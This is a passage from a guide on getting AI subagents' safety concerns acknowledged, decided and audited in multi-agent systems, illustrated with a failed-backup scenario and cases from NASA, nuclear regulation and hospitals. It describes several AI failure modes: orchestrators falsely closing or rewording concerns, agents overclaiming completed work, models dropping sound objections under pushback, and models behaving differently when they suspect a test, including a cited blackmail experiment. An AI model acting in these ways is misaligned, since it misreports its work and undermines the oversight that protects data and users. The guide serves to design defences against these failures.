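Escalate also suspends the agent whose own plan or action is in question. If the backup subagent escalated its finding this way, the system would stop its harmless tests while the clean-up subagent carried on towards 02:40. The engine would instead have to suspend the clean-up subagent when it tries to delete. Tallam's engine could do this in principle, because it keeps track of earlier events in a session and can, for example, block an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside. But somebody would need to have already written a policy linking failed restores to deletions, whereas a subagent can raise a concern about a danger nobody foresaw.

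The two designs fit together well. Tallam compares the store of pending approvals to a workflow engine, and such engines can usually run timers, so an operator could give each pending approval an owner and a deadline and include it in the sweep. It is still unknown how well the architecture works with live agents. Tallam built and measured only the core of the policy engine, where each check took a few millionths of a second. He argues for the design's guarantees but doesn't formally prove them.

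### When the record itself fails

A subagent that writes a concern and gets no confirmation will probably write it again. Similarly, on data link, some aircraft resend a message when the network doesn't acknowledge it, so the controller receives it twice. The GOLD manual tells controllers to answer both copies and make sure the answers don't conflict. For agents, the program can give each concern a key made from the subagent's run and the failed test, and return the existing concern's number when the same key arrives again. If two records for one fault still get through, the scheduler should keep job 71 on hold until both are closed.

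An owner may leave with concerns still open, as when an engineer goes off shift or an orchestrator's session ends. In air traffic data link, before a control centre ends its connection with an aircraft, its system should show the controller any open messages and confirm that they are closed. The tracking program can likewise show open concerns when a person signs off or an orchestrator files its final report, and refuse the sign-off or report until another owner has accepted each one. An orchestrator that crashes can't hand over anything, so the sweep also checks that every owner still exists. For people, this check needs an up-to-date rota.

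If the sweep crashes at 01:50, no more concerns will be marked overdue, and the list will look as if nothing is wrong. GitLab missed its backup failures in a similar way, because nobody noticed that the error emails weren't arriving. A second program on a different machine should therefore check the time the sweep last recorded and page a person if it is more than three minutes old. That program can crash too, and so could a third. The scheduler can guard against this by refusing to start any irreversible job when the last sweep is more than five minutes old. Job 71 would then wait even if both programs had been down all night.

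An orchestrator trying to finish by 03:00 might mark concern 112 closed, or reword it until it sounds minor. It may not mean to deceive anyone, only to clear what looks like an obstacle. Agents should therefore have no direct access to the database. They should send requests to the tracking program, which identifies the agent making each request and allows only the changes in the table of states. No one should overwrite an entry, and each correction should be a new entry with its own author.

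Each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, to expose changes made outside the program. If somebody alters the 02:01 entry, its hash and all later ones no longer match. Tallam's architecture also has an audit record that reveals tampering, and this worked as designed in tests of the core. An intruder with full control of the database could still recompute every hash or cut off the latest entries, so the program should send the newest hash every few minutes to a system the agents can't reach. The hashes also don't show whether an entry was true when an agent wrote it, so they will match even if a subagent reports a restore test that it never ran.

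## Deciding a concern and answering the agent that raised it

The tracking program won't close concern 112 until its decision field contains an answer, a reason and a name, but it can't check whether the answer is good. It would accept both "Reviewed, no action needed" and a careful explanation of why the old tables are safe to delete. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which answers are acceptable, who may give each one, and how the answer reaches the agent that raised the concern.

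### Five ways to end a concern

Five kinds of decision cover nearly every case.

| Decision | What the record must contain | Who may give it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | What changes, and the test that will show it worked | Somebody with authority over the threatened job |
| Risk accepted | What could go wrong, how likely it is, why that is tolerable and until when | A named person with authority over whatever could be lost |
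| Rejected | Which part of the finding is wrong, with evidence | Somebody with authority over the job who did not do the work in question |
| Merged | The number of the concern that stays open, which takes over the earlier deadline | The tracking program, if both name the same fault and the same job; otherwise a person |
| Withdrawn | What the agent that raised it has learned since | That agent, with a person's agreement if the job is irreversible |

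Accepting a risk is the easiest decision to misuse, because it needs no work and sounds responsible. The acceptance should have an end date, so that a risk accepted for one night doesn't become permanent. The person accepting the risk must also have the authority to lose what is at stake. With the earlier figures, deleting the old tables without a working backup has an expected cost of $20,000 and a worst case of $1,000,000. If the engineer can approve spending of $5,000, she can't accept that risk alone, however sure she is of the new tables.

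A reply that rejects a concern has to address the finding itself. If a subagent reports that a backup won't restore, the reply "You tested Monday's file, and last night's restored at 01:30" contradicts the finding, and somebody can check it. "The copying is going well" might be true, but it doesn't contradict the finding.

The decision has to change what the software can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory reviews from gates. An advisory review can record a rejection while the rejected action can still run, whereas a gate is connected to the point where the action starts. If the engineer writes "do not delete" in the record but the scheduler never reads that field, her decision is only advisory and the deletion can still run.

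### The images of Columbia's wing

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The US military could have tried to take pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for them.

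In one request, Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the debris, asked a manager in his engineering department whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". Two other managers had already approached the military when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about it on 22 January. She asked other managers whether they had a requirement for the pictures. None did, so she had the request cancelled without consulting the debris team that wanted them.

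The managers refused because there was no formal requirement for the pictures. But the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether there was a danger. The board wrote that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally somebody must prove it is safe. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he didn't send it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Nobody can know whether pictures would have saved them, because a rescue would have been difficult even if NASA had understood the damage at once.

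In the table's terms, Ham rejected the request for a reason unrelated to the wing. The people who had asked learned of the refusal indirectly and had no obvious next person to ask. An orchestrator could easily do the same if it asks the six copying subagents whether any of them needs the backup, because each will truthfully say no.

### Why the questioned party shouldn't decide alone

The agent or person whose work is in question usually knows most about it, so it makes sense to ask for their view. But they have already judged the matter once, and whoever raised the concern thinks they were wrong. They also want to finish. At Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, a nurse about to give chemotherapy noticed that the patient hadn't had two required tests. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, the doctor told her twice to go ahead. She called the head of cancer services,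 who told the doctor that the nurse was right. After the doctor abused the nurse over the phone for reporting him, the head of cancer services took him off duty.

If the doctor had been allowed to close it, the concern would have ended at his first refusal. He had decided that the treatment could start, and the nurse's objection didn't change his mind, but nothing suggests that he wanted to harm the patient.

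Jarmak cites direct evidence that coding agents overrate their own work. In 1,750 runs over 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted its work every time, but an external test found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. In Jarmak's design, a worker's own report can never complete a piece of work; only evidence that somebody else has observed can. The same rule suits concerns, because an agent that says it has solved a problem it caused is also reporting on its own work.

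### The nuclear regulator's differing opinions

Several organisations have written procedures for employees who think a decision is wrong. One of the most detailed belongs to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Under the NRC's directive (NRC, 2023), they should normally try informal discussion first. The opinion must describe the agency's position, the disagreement, the likely consequences if nothing changes and some alternatives.

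| Step | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| The programme's manager screens the opinion | 10 |
| The manager tries to settle it informally | 10 |
| The agency appoints a panel, normally of three | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| A senior manager decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The panel's chair normally comes from another office, and the panel should exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. One member normally comes from a list that the submitter may supply. Before investigating, the panel summarizes the issues and sends the summary to the submitter to correct, as in a readback.

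The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and may disagree with the panel but has to give the submitter written reasons that an outsider could follow. The process gets its independence from the panel and the appeal. An employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners, who aim to answer within 77 business days. If every step took its full time, the process would last 227 business days, or about ten and a half months.

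These are goals, and managers can extend them by giving a reason and a new date. The NRC relies on senior managers to act at once on issues that look immediately dangerous. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced nuclear power, has urged the agency to keep getting faster, match its response to each issue's safety significance, and develop ways to settle opinions without escalation.

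Two smaller rules carry over well to agents. A submitter can withdraw an opinion at any time before the decision, but managers may still pursue the issue, and the agency keeps the file. The agency also won't reconsider an issue it has already decided unless there is significant new information. The first rule keeps a concern from being lost when the agent that raised it drops it, and the second keeps an agent from reopening a decided concern every night without significant new information.

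### NASA's path to the top

The Columbia accident changed how NASA handles disagreement. The investigation board recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for a programme's schedule or cost. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA now has engineering, safety and medical authorities with a chain of command parallel to the project managers' and funding that doesn't depend on the project. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* page acknowledges past accidents in which sound objections never reached the people deciding.

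An engineer who objects to a decision notifies one of these authorities. The two sides first establish where they disagree. Each then describes the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. An engineer who still disagrees can appeal level by level, as far as the NASA Administrator. The authority guides the engineer through this process, so Rocha would have had someone responsible for carrying his request. The authority is also expected to look for people who may disagree before they file anything.

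Hyde and colleagues describe the review as "timely" but give no number of days, which is a weakness if a launch date is near. They also warn about "churn", where a disagreement drags on because nobody files a formal dissent, or because the person who filed one won't accept the final answer. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier version of the process let staff agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a dissent. The middle choice is useful, and a subagent could record it too, so that later readers of the log would know it had doubts and decided not to contest the matter.

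The formal steps can also save time when a concern is escalated. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* note that working through the disagreement first gives the next manager a clear presentation of the issue, even if the two sides don't settle it. An engineer woken at 02:06 would benefit from the same clear presentation.

### Hospital alerts that only the board can close

Virginia Mason hospital borrowed its procedure for reporting safety problems from Toyota in 2002. Staff report by phone or online anything that has harmed or could harm a patient, and a senior executive responds to the serious cases in person. Under the old system, error reports had often gone months without action.

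Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* says the hospital's rules require red alerts, for serious harm, to be resolved within 24 hours, orange alerts within 72 hours and yellow alerts within a week. These limits don't show how long the cases took.

After some years, the hospital had to change its rules on closing alerts. Executives sometimes wanted to close a case to be rid of it, while the safety specialist doubted that the underlying problem was solved. Since January 2007, the responsible executive has had to present every red alert to a committee of the hospital's board, and the alert stays open until the board agrees to close it. The board sometimes sends the executive back to do more work. Board members get monthly updates on open cases, so closing one can evidently take far longer than the 24 hours allowed for the first response. An operator likewise needs a short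 limit for making the situation safe and a longer one for proving that the cause is gone.

Employees at Virginia Mason Medical Center told managers that they hadn't reported problems because nothing had happened when they did so before. Reporting grew once people saw quick repairs, but staff still asked for a way to see how the hospital was handling their alerts, and it added one in 2015. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that the hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014, and slides from Virginia Mason Medical Center (2021) show 85,000 in total. These figures come from the hospital and its own institute, which teaches the method to others, and they count reports rather than injuries avoided.

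### The European deadlines for a reply

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has the clearest rules on answering people who raise concerns. An organisation that receives an internal report about a breach of EU law must acknowledge it within seven days, and within three months of the acknowledgment it must tell the person what it has done or plans to do, and why. An impartial person or department must follow up on the report. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, a whistleblower who has also reported to the authorities can go public without losing the law's protection.

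Public authorities may close a report without further work if it is clearly minor or only repeats an earlier one. They must still tell the whistleblower about the decision and give reasons.

| Procedure | Who answers | Time allowed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | A senior manager, after an independent panel's report | 135 business days | One appeal, with a goal of 77 business days |
| NASA | A manager, with a separate technical authority involved | No number | Each higher level, up to the Administrator |
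| Virginia Mason | A senior executive | 24 hours, 72 hours or a week | Head of quality, then the chief executive; the board for red alerts |
| EU directive | An impartial person or department | 7 days to acknowledge, 3 months to answer | Public authorities, then the public |

All of them involve someone other than the person whose decision is in dispute, and all let the person who objects take the concern further after a bad answer. The NRC and the EU directive also require the reply to give reasons. None of them lets the person who objects decide the outcome, and the NRC expects submitters to carry out the final decision even if they still disagree.

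Even a well-designed procedure may change little in practice. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent*, which compares the dissent channels of US agencies, found few public success stories. It distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from channels that investigate and reach a conclusion. A shared file of "issues found" would be the first kind, and agents could add to it for months without anyone deciding what to do about the concerns.

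### Whether an agent may close minor concerns

The argument for letting an orchestrator or another AI agent close minor concerns is mostly that it saves people time. At Virginia Mason, about 1% of alerts are red, 8% orange and 91% yellow. If agents' concerns had the same mix and a person spent six minutes on each, 1,000 concerns would take 100 hours, and 910 of them would be minor. If an agent closed those, the person would have nine hours of work left and could do it properly. The EU directive's rules for public authorities follow the same reasoning.

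The argument against letting the agent close minor concerns is that somebody first has to decide which ones are minor. Virginia Mason at first accepted only "significant" events as alerts, and its staff spent so long arguing over what was significant that repairs were late. In 2005 it dropped the distinction and accepted all events. Even a small error rate in the grading also matters. If 2% of the 910 "minor" concerns were really serious, the agent would close 18 serious concerns without a person seeing them, more than the 10 that were labelled red.

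Grading concerns by the job they threaten, as the hold already does, avoids that argument. An agent may then close a concern about work that is easy to undo, if it gives a reason and the concern isn't about its own work. If it closes one wrongly, somebody can still reverse the mistake. When the backup subagent questions the orchestrator's schedule, the orchestrator can answer the concern but can't close it.

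A second AI agent is more independent than the orchestrator because it isn't trying to finish by 03:00, but it is less independent if both run on the same model.

### When the agent agrees too easily

A language model may give way after one sentence of disagreement, whereas a human dissenter usually has to be persuaded or worn down. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers of three commercial models to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58.2% of cases, moving from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Because the 14.7% is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong, the models gave up a larger share of their right answers.

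The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be firmer. The questions also had known answers, whereas a subagent defending its report of a failed restore can point to a log. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, but changed their minds less often when they could see their own first answer. This suggests showing a subagent its original concern and evidence whenever someone disputes the concern.

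Suppose subagents raise 100 concerns, 60 of them sound, and the orchestrator replies to each with "Are you sure?" If the subagents drop 40% of them regardless of merit, they withdraw 24 sound concerns and 16 mistaken ones. The withdrawn concerns are 60% sound, the same as the original 100, so a withdrawal gives the operator no evidence about whether a concern was sound. Even if subagents dropped 40% of the mistaken concerns and only 20% of the sound ones, 12 of the 28 withdrawn concerns would be sound.

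The program should let a subagent withdraw a concern only if the withdrawal is based on a new fact. Suppose a subagent reports that last night's backup won't restore. If the orchestrator replies "the backup restored fine last week" and the subagent answers "You're right, this is probably a test artefact", the program should refuse the withdrawal, because last week's restore doesn't show that last night's file works. If the subagent reruns the test on the correct file and it restores, the new log goes into the record and the withdrawal can stand once a person has agreed. Likewise, a subagent's agreement with a rejection shouldn't count as a reason for rejecting the concern.

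### Who receives the answer

By the time the engineer decides, the backup subagent has ended. The reply still matters, because the subagent that found the problem is well placed to notice if the answer doesn't address it. If the software can resume the subagent with its history intact, the program should do that to deliver the reply.

Otherwise somebody has to stand in for the agent that raised the concern. When an NRC employee wants to stay anonymous, a manager similarly submits the opinion for them and relays messages in both directions. For an agent, the program can start a new subagent and give it the original concern, the stored evidence and the decision. The program should leave out the orchestrator's commentary, which could sway the new subagent. The new subagent checks whether anything in the evidence contradicts the decision or its reason. If so, it can object once. The objection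 goes to a different person unless the first one changes the decision.

The stand-in sees only what is in the record. It can't make a bad decision safe, but it can catch a reply that doesn't address the evidence. Nobody was in a position to do that for Columbia's engineers.

Later agents need the answer as well. If the head of operations accepts a risk until Friday, tonight's backup subagent will raise the same concern again unless its task message includes the decision and its end date. The program should add both, with an instruction to report anything that has changed.

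### What developers offer their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says that some Claude models working inside the company can escalate concerns directly, and that Anthropic is working to expand these options. Anthropic also says it will explain its reasoning to Claude and ask for its views on major decisions that affect it. The constitution sets no deadline for answering a particular concern.

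Anthropic had already committed in November 2025 to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences about future models, but it said it was not committing to act on those preferences. In the terms of the comparison of US agencies, this is a reporting channel with no promise of resolution.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a different approach called confessions. After answering, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that report only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. A confession covers the model's own conduct, so it wouldn't include a danger in another agent's schedule. The method also doesn't require anybody to reply.

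None of this would have helped with job 71, because these channels run between a model and the company that trained it, and the engineer doesn't work for that company. An operator that wants subagents to get answers has to build a way to reply into its own system.

### The decision at 08:20

The engineer accepts concern 112 at 08:03. She can reject it only if the finding is wrong, and the restore log shows that it isn't. She looks for another copy of the database and finds none. She can't accept the risk alone either, because the possible loss is far more than she can approve. At 08:20 she writes her answer:

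| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Fix: job 71 stays on hold until a new backup restores |
| Reason | The backup from last night doesn't restore, and no other copy exists |
| Given by | Engineer in charge, 08:20 |
| Next step | Run the backup job again this morning |
| Check | A subagent that did not make the backup restores it, and a program compares row counts, by 12:00 |

The program gives the decision, the original concern and the restore log to a new subagent, which objects at 08:24. It agrees with the hold but points out that, according to the last lines of the log, the backup file breaks off partway through the orders table because the backup disk was full. Running the same job again would produce another incomplete file.

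The engineer had read only the top of the log, where the restore error was. At 08:29 she adds a line to the decision, sending the new backup to a larger disk, and the stand-in confirms that this deals with the cause. The new backup restores at 11:10. When the program closes the concern, it also adds the outcome to the task message for the next backup subagent, which will start by checking the free space on the disk.

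## Auditing closed concerns and testing the loop

When the program closed concern 112 at 11:11, the record contained a decision, a reason, a name and a check. It would have contained the same entries if the subagent had reported a restore it never ran. To find out whether the loop works, an operator has to look at what the concerns were about, as researchers did with hospital alerts.

### Alerts that doctors opened

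*Timely follow-up of abnormal diagnostic imaging test results in an outpatient setting* (Singh and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a US Department of Veterans Affairs facility. Software recorded whether a clinician opened each alert within two weeks. The researchers then read the medical records and contacted clinicians to see whether anyone had acted within four weeks, for example by ordering another test.

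| Alert | Number | No timely follow-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 979 | 71 | 7.3% |
| Not opened | 217 | 21 | 9.7% |
| All | 1,196 | 92 | 7.7% |

The difference between 7.3% and 9.7% could easily be due to chance. Somebody had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that went without follow-up, so a list of unread alerts would have missed 77% of the failures. Nearly all 92 patients needed further tests or treatment.

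When the system alerted two clinicians instead of one, the odds of missing the follow-up roughly doubled, which supports giving each concern a single owner. When the radiologist also spoke to someone, the odds were about an eighth of what they were otherwise. But radiologists may have phoned about the most alarming scans, which would probably have received more attention anyway.

An Australian emergency department later made electronic acknowledgement compulsory. Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020), in *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, report that the share of acknowledged results rose from 70.6% to 100%. But the two figures measure different things. Before the change, a result counted as acknowledged if the researchers found evidence that a doctor had dealt with it, nearly always in the discharge summary. Afterwards, a doctor only had to click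 a button on the report, which then disappeared from the list. The researchers say it is unclear whether patients received better care. A measure that stays at 100% also can't show later improvement or decline.

In *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, White, Aronson and colleagues (2022) checked whether 593 recommendations from radiologists had been carried out. Appointment and test data showed that 69.1% were complete. After reading the full medical records, the researchers raised this to 87.4%, partly because they counted a doctor's documented reason for disagreeing as closing the loop. In 43 of the 75 cases still open, the doctors and the patient had agreed on a plan but nobody had ordered or scheduled it. A record that stopped at "decided" would have shown those 43 cases as successes.

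Systems that track follow-up can reach completion rates of 90%, according to the review *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*. However, some of the studies behind that figure counted a follow-up as complete if the tracking system had marked it complete.

### A reactor that was clean on paper

The cooling water at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can corrode ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel beside it. The only thing holding back the pressure was a thin stainless-steel lining that wasn't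 designed to do so.

Staff had reported the acid two years earlier. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, they opened at least three condition reports, the plant's records of problems, about deposits on and around the lid. They closed the reports 14 to 21 days later without finding the leak. In the note closing the third report, they claimed that workers had removed the deposits, and added: "No boric acid induced damage to the head surface was noted". The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) explains that workers had cleaned only part of the lid and then inspected only that part.

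In July 2000 the plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid. The auditors had read the condition report, but they hadn't looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes, which showed deposits still there near the centre. An NRC inspector had also reviewed one of the three reports and found the corrective actions appropriate. By then the plant was running again, and it ran until February 2002.

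Earlier false closures had made this one easier. In the early 1990s the plant cancelled a plan to cut larger inspection openings around the lid, partly because staff had recorded that cleaning had succeeded without them. The NRC later found that acid had remained after two of those cleanings. The plant closed a 1998 report because earlier inspections had found no corrosion, although nobody had inspected the steel under all the deposits. An agent that searches old concerns for precedents could likewise treat a false closure as evidence.

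The leak left signs elsewhere too. Acid kept clogging the air coolers, and staff cleaned them eleven more times after repairing the valve they had blamed. Rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks, so staff moved the sampling points, which made the filters last longer. A 2001 condition report included a plan to find the source, but nobody tracked the plan to completion.

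The NRC concluded that the company had acted wilfully and proposed a fine of $5.45 million, most of it for running the plant with the leak. Adding more required fields to the record would have achieved little, because staff had filled in the existing ones.

### The check that closes concern 112

Davis-Besse suggests that someone other than the person who made a fix has to check it, and that the check has to examine the thing itself, including the places where the fix might have failed. Last night's backup, for example, broke off partway through the orders table, so a check that restored only the customers table would have passed.

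For the migration, the check is a completed restore from a new backup. It has four steps:

1. Before the backup starts, a program writes a random code into a small table in the database. When the backup finishes, the program replaces it with a second code.
2. A subagent that didn't make the backup restores the whole file on an empty machine that has no connection to the live database.
3. A program compares the number of rows in every table, and a checksum (a short number computed from the contents), with the figures for the database at the moment of the backup.
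4. The subagent reports the code it finds in the restored copy.

If the subagent reports the first code, it has read the backup. If it reports the second, it has read the live database by mistake, and if it reports neither, it may not have run the restore. The code proves only that one row came back, so all the tables still need to be compared. As with a readback, the subagent has to supply something it can't copy from the message that asked for the check.

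This check happens before the program lifts the hold. A few days later, a person should audit every closed concern that threatened an irreversible job and a random sample of the rest. For concern 112, she has the latest backup restored, not the one from that morning. If the database keeps growing, the larger disk that the engineer chose will fill up too, and the morning's successful restore would not reveal that.

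The auditor should read the original concern, investigate it and write down what she finds before reading the closing note. Otherwise she may look only where the note says the work was done, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did. Outside checks can still find mistakes at a plant with that history. In 2025 NRC inspectors found that Davis-Besse staff had skipped a required evaluation after wrongly deciding that a condition had no effect on the equipment. The inspectors rated the finding as having very low safety significance.

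### Five measures and how to game them

| Measure | Formula | How to improve the number without improving the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | Time of the correct readback − time raised | Count a receipt as a readback, or start the clock when the message arrives |
| Time to decide | Time of the decision − time raised | Reject concerns or accept risks without reading the evidence |
| Lapse rate | Concerns that ended without a decision ÷ concerns that needed one by now | Extend deadlines, or relabel concerns as status reports |
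| False-closure rate | Audited closures where the problem remains ÷ closures audited | Audit easy cases, or read the note and not the thing itself |
| Reopening rate | Closures reopened within 30 days ÷ closures at least 30 days old | Open a new concern each time, or never look again |

Concern 112's time to acknowledge is three minutes, because the correct readback came at 02:04. Its time to decide is 6 hours and 19 minutes, which looks bad, but the hold kept the old tables safe all night. If the orchestrator had been able to close the concern at 02:05 as "backup issue noted", the time to decide would have been four minutes. The concern hasn't lapsed, because the hold moved the point of no return past 02:40.

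An operator who rewards speed will therefore tend to get false closures. Suppose two operators each close 200 concerns in a month, and auditors examine 50 of each operator's closures at random:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to decide | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Lapse rate | 2% | 0% |
| Reopening rate | 5% | 1% |
| Problems still there in 50 audited closures | 1 | 9 |

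Operator B looks better on every measure except its false-closure rate, which is 18%. About 36 of its 200 closed concerns are therefore probably still problems. With only 50 audits, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 31%, and Operator A's could be as high as 11%. The gap between the operators is still unlikely to be chance.

The low reopening rate is misleading because a closure is reopened only if somebody looks at it again. A rise in the rate after auditing begins is usually good news. The lapse rate also misses problems that a subagent noticed but never raised, which show up only in the subagents' logs.

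Averages can also hide long delays. If 99 concerns get a decision in two minutes and one waits nine hours, the median is two minutes. The operator should report the slowest cases separately, along with the share of concerns that missed their response deadline.

### Planting a concern

Audits only cover concerns that somebody raised. To find out whether a concern would get through on a bad night, the operator has to plant one and follow it. The drill can start at any level:

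| Where it starts | What the operator plants | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent in the third layer | A backup file that breaks off partway | The subagent notices, and the concern survives every handover |
| A subagent's report to the orchestrator | A well-worded concern about job 71 | The orchestrator reads it back correctly and holds the right job |
| The tracking program | A record with no owner | The sweep finds it and pages somebody |
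| The paging service | A page to the engineer on call | She wakes up, accepts it and can log in |

Drills at the top of the table test the whole route, and the others help to locate a break. A distinctive error code in the planted fault also helps, because the operator can search each agent's log for it. The concern stopped at the last agent whose log contains the code. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, sorts failures in a similar way. It counts a "hand-off loss" when the orchestrator had information but never wrote it into a message to the subagent, and an implementation error when the subagent had the information and still got it wrong. Hand-off losses happen as information passes down to subagents, but the same method should work for concerns passing up.

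The operator should repeat each drill with something broken:

- **Responder absent.** The engineer agrees beforehand to ignore her phone. The drill passes if the next person answers or the hold lasts until morning.
- **Channel down.** The operator disables the paging account. The second channel has to reach somebody, or the hold has to stand without anyone.
- **Orchestrator restarted.** The operator stops the orchestrator at 02:03, before its correct readback, and starts a new one with an empty context. The new one has to find concern 112 on the list and answer it.

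In each case the operator judges the result by checking the scheduler to see whether job 71 ran, because the agents' messages may read well even when the drill failed.

Drills can cause accidents. They should run on a copy of the database, so that no real data is lost if a deletion goes ahead, and a real concern must always take priority over drills. Afterwards, somebody has to replace the planted backup with a good one, or the company will be left with a broken backup.

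Testing each agent separately isn't enough. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) warns that models which pass tests alone may fail in an orchestrated system. In its pilot rounds, the study's score for how faithfully Llama 3.3 70B read its material fell from 89% to 11%, and the model never detected the technical errors. This result comes from one older model in a pilot, so it is a reason to run drills on the whole chain, but it doesn't show how often the chain fails.

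Nobody seems to have published a test that follows a concern from a subagent to a person's decision, though companies may have run such tests privately. Existing benchmarks come close. *MS-Eval* (2026) is about how agents delegate work to subagents. In their tests of orchestrators, Mao and colleagues recorded whether each subagent's response came back, which responses the orchestrator adopted and whether a recovery undid the damage. An operator could record the same things in a drill. The researchers also had experts rescore 96 runs to check their AI judge, which matched the experts on a yes-or-no outcome 92.7% of the time. An operator who uses a model to score drills should do the same check, because a judge that gets one drill in fourteen wrong is too inaccurate to measure a lapse rate of 1%.

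### What 300 drills can prove

Suppose the operator runs 300 drills and none of them lapses. The true lapse rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can stay hidden for 300 tries. If the true rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no lapse in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n**

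For 300 drills, this gives 0.99%. If the true rate were 1%, the operator would see 300 clean drills only about 5% of the time, so a higher rate is hard to believe.

| Drills without a lapse | 95% upper limit on the lapse rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single lapse in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the conditions in the drills, in the proportions in which the operator ran them. If the 300 drills consist of 60 in each of five conditions, the limit for any one condition is 4.9%. Lowering it to 1% for every condition would take about 1,500 drills in total. The 300 clean results give no limit for a condition that the operator never drilled.

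For example, the escalation ladder with a single paging channel fails 0.8% of the time when the channel works and 5.8% of the time overall. If an operator runs 300 drills, all with the channel up, there is about a 9% chance that none of them fails. The operator would then report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, when the real rate is 5.8%.

The drills also have to be independent. Running the same planted fault 300 times in one night, with the same model and task message, may provide little more evidence than running it once. The operator should vary the fault, the job, the wording and the load.

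Drills that page a real person are harder to run in large numbers than drills that only test software. A program can stand in for the engineer in most drills, but those drills don't show whether she wakes up. One real page a week for a year makes 52 drills, and if she answers every one, the 95% upper limit on her miss rate is still 5.6%. Proving that people answer 99% of the time would take almost six years at that rate, with no misses. For an irreversible job, it is quicker to prove that the hold works when nobody answers.

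### When the agents suspect a drill

A drill measures real behaviour only if the agents behave as they would in ordinary work, and models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

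Models that suspect a test can behave very differently. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment with the blackmail scenario that Gomez later used, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. The experiment didn't assign the model to either belief, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. Both results are from 2025, and newer models are probably better at spotting a test.

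This would mean that an orchestrator that recognises a drill handles the concern more carefully than it would a real one, so drills would pass too often. An orchestrator could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real concern because it looks like a drill.

The operator can make drills harder to recognise by copying details from past concerns, running the drills inside ordinary jobs and keeping words such as "test" out of file names. Every task message can also say that drills happen and that agents should treat every concern as real. This is honest, and it gives agents the same reason to suspect a drill whether or not one is running.

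The operator should then search the logs for remarks about being tested. If agents voiced suspicion in 90 of the 300 clean drills, the other 210 give an upper limit of 1.4% instead of 1%. Agents may suspect a drill without writing it down, so even this limit could be too low. The operator should also compare the drills with the audits of real concerns. If 2% of drilled concerns end in false closure and 10% of real ones do, the drills are too easy or the agents are recognising them.
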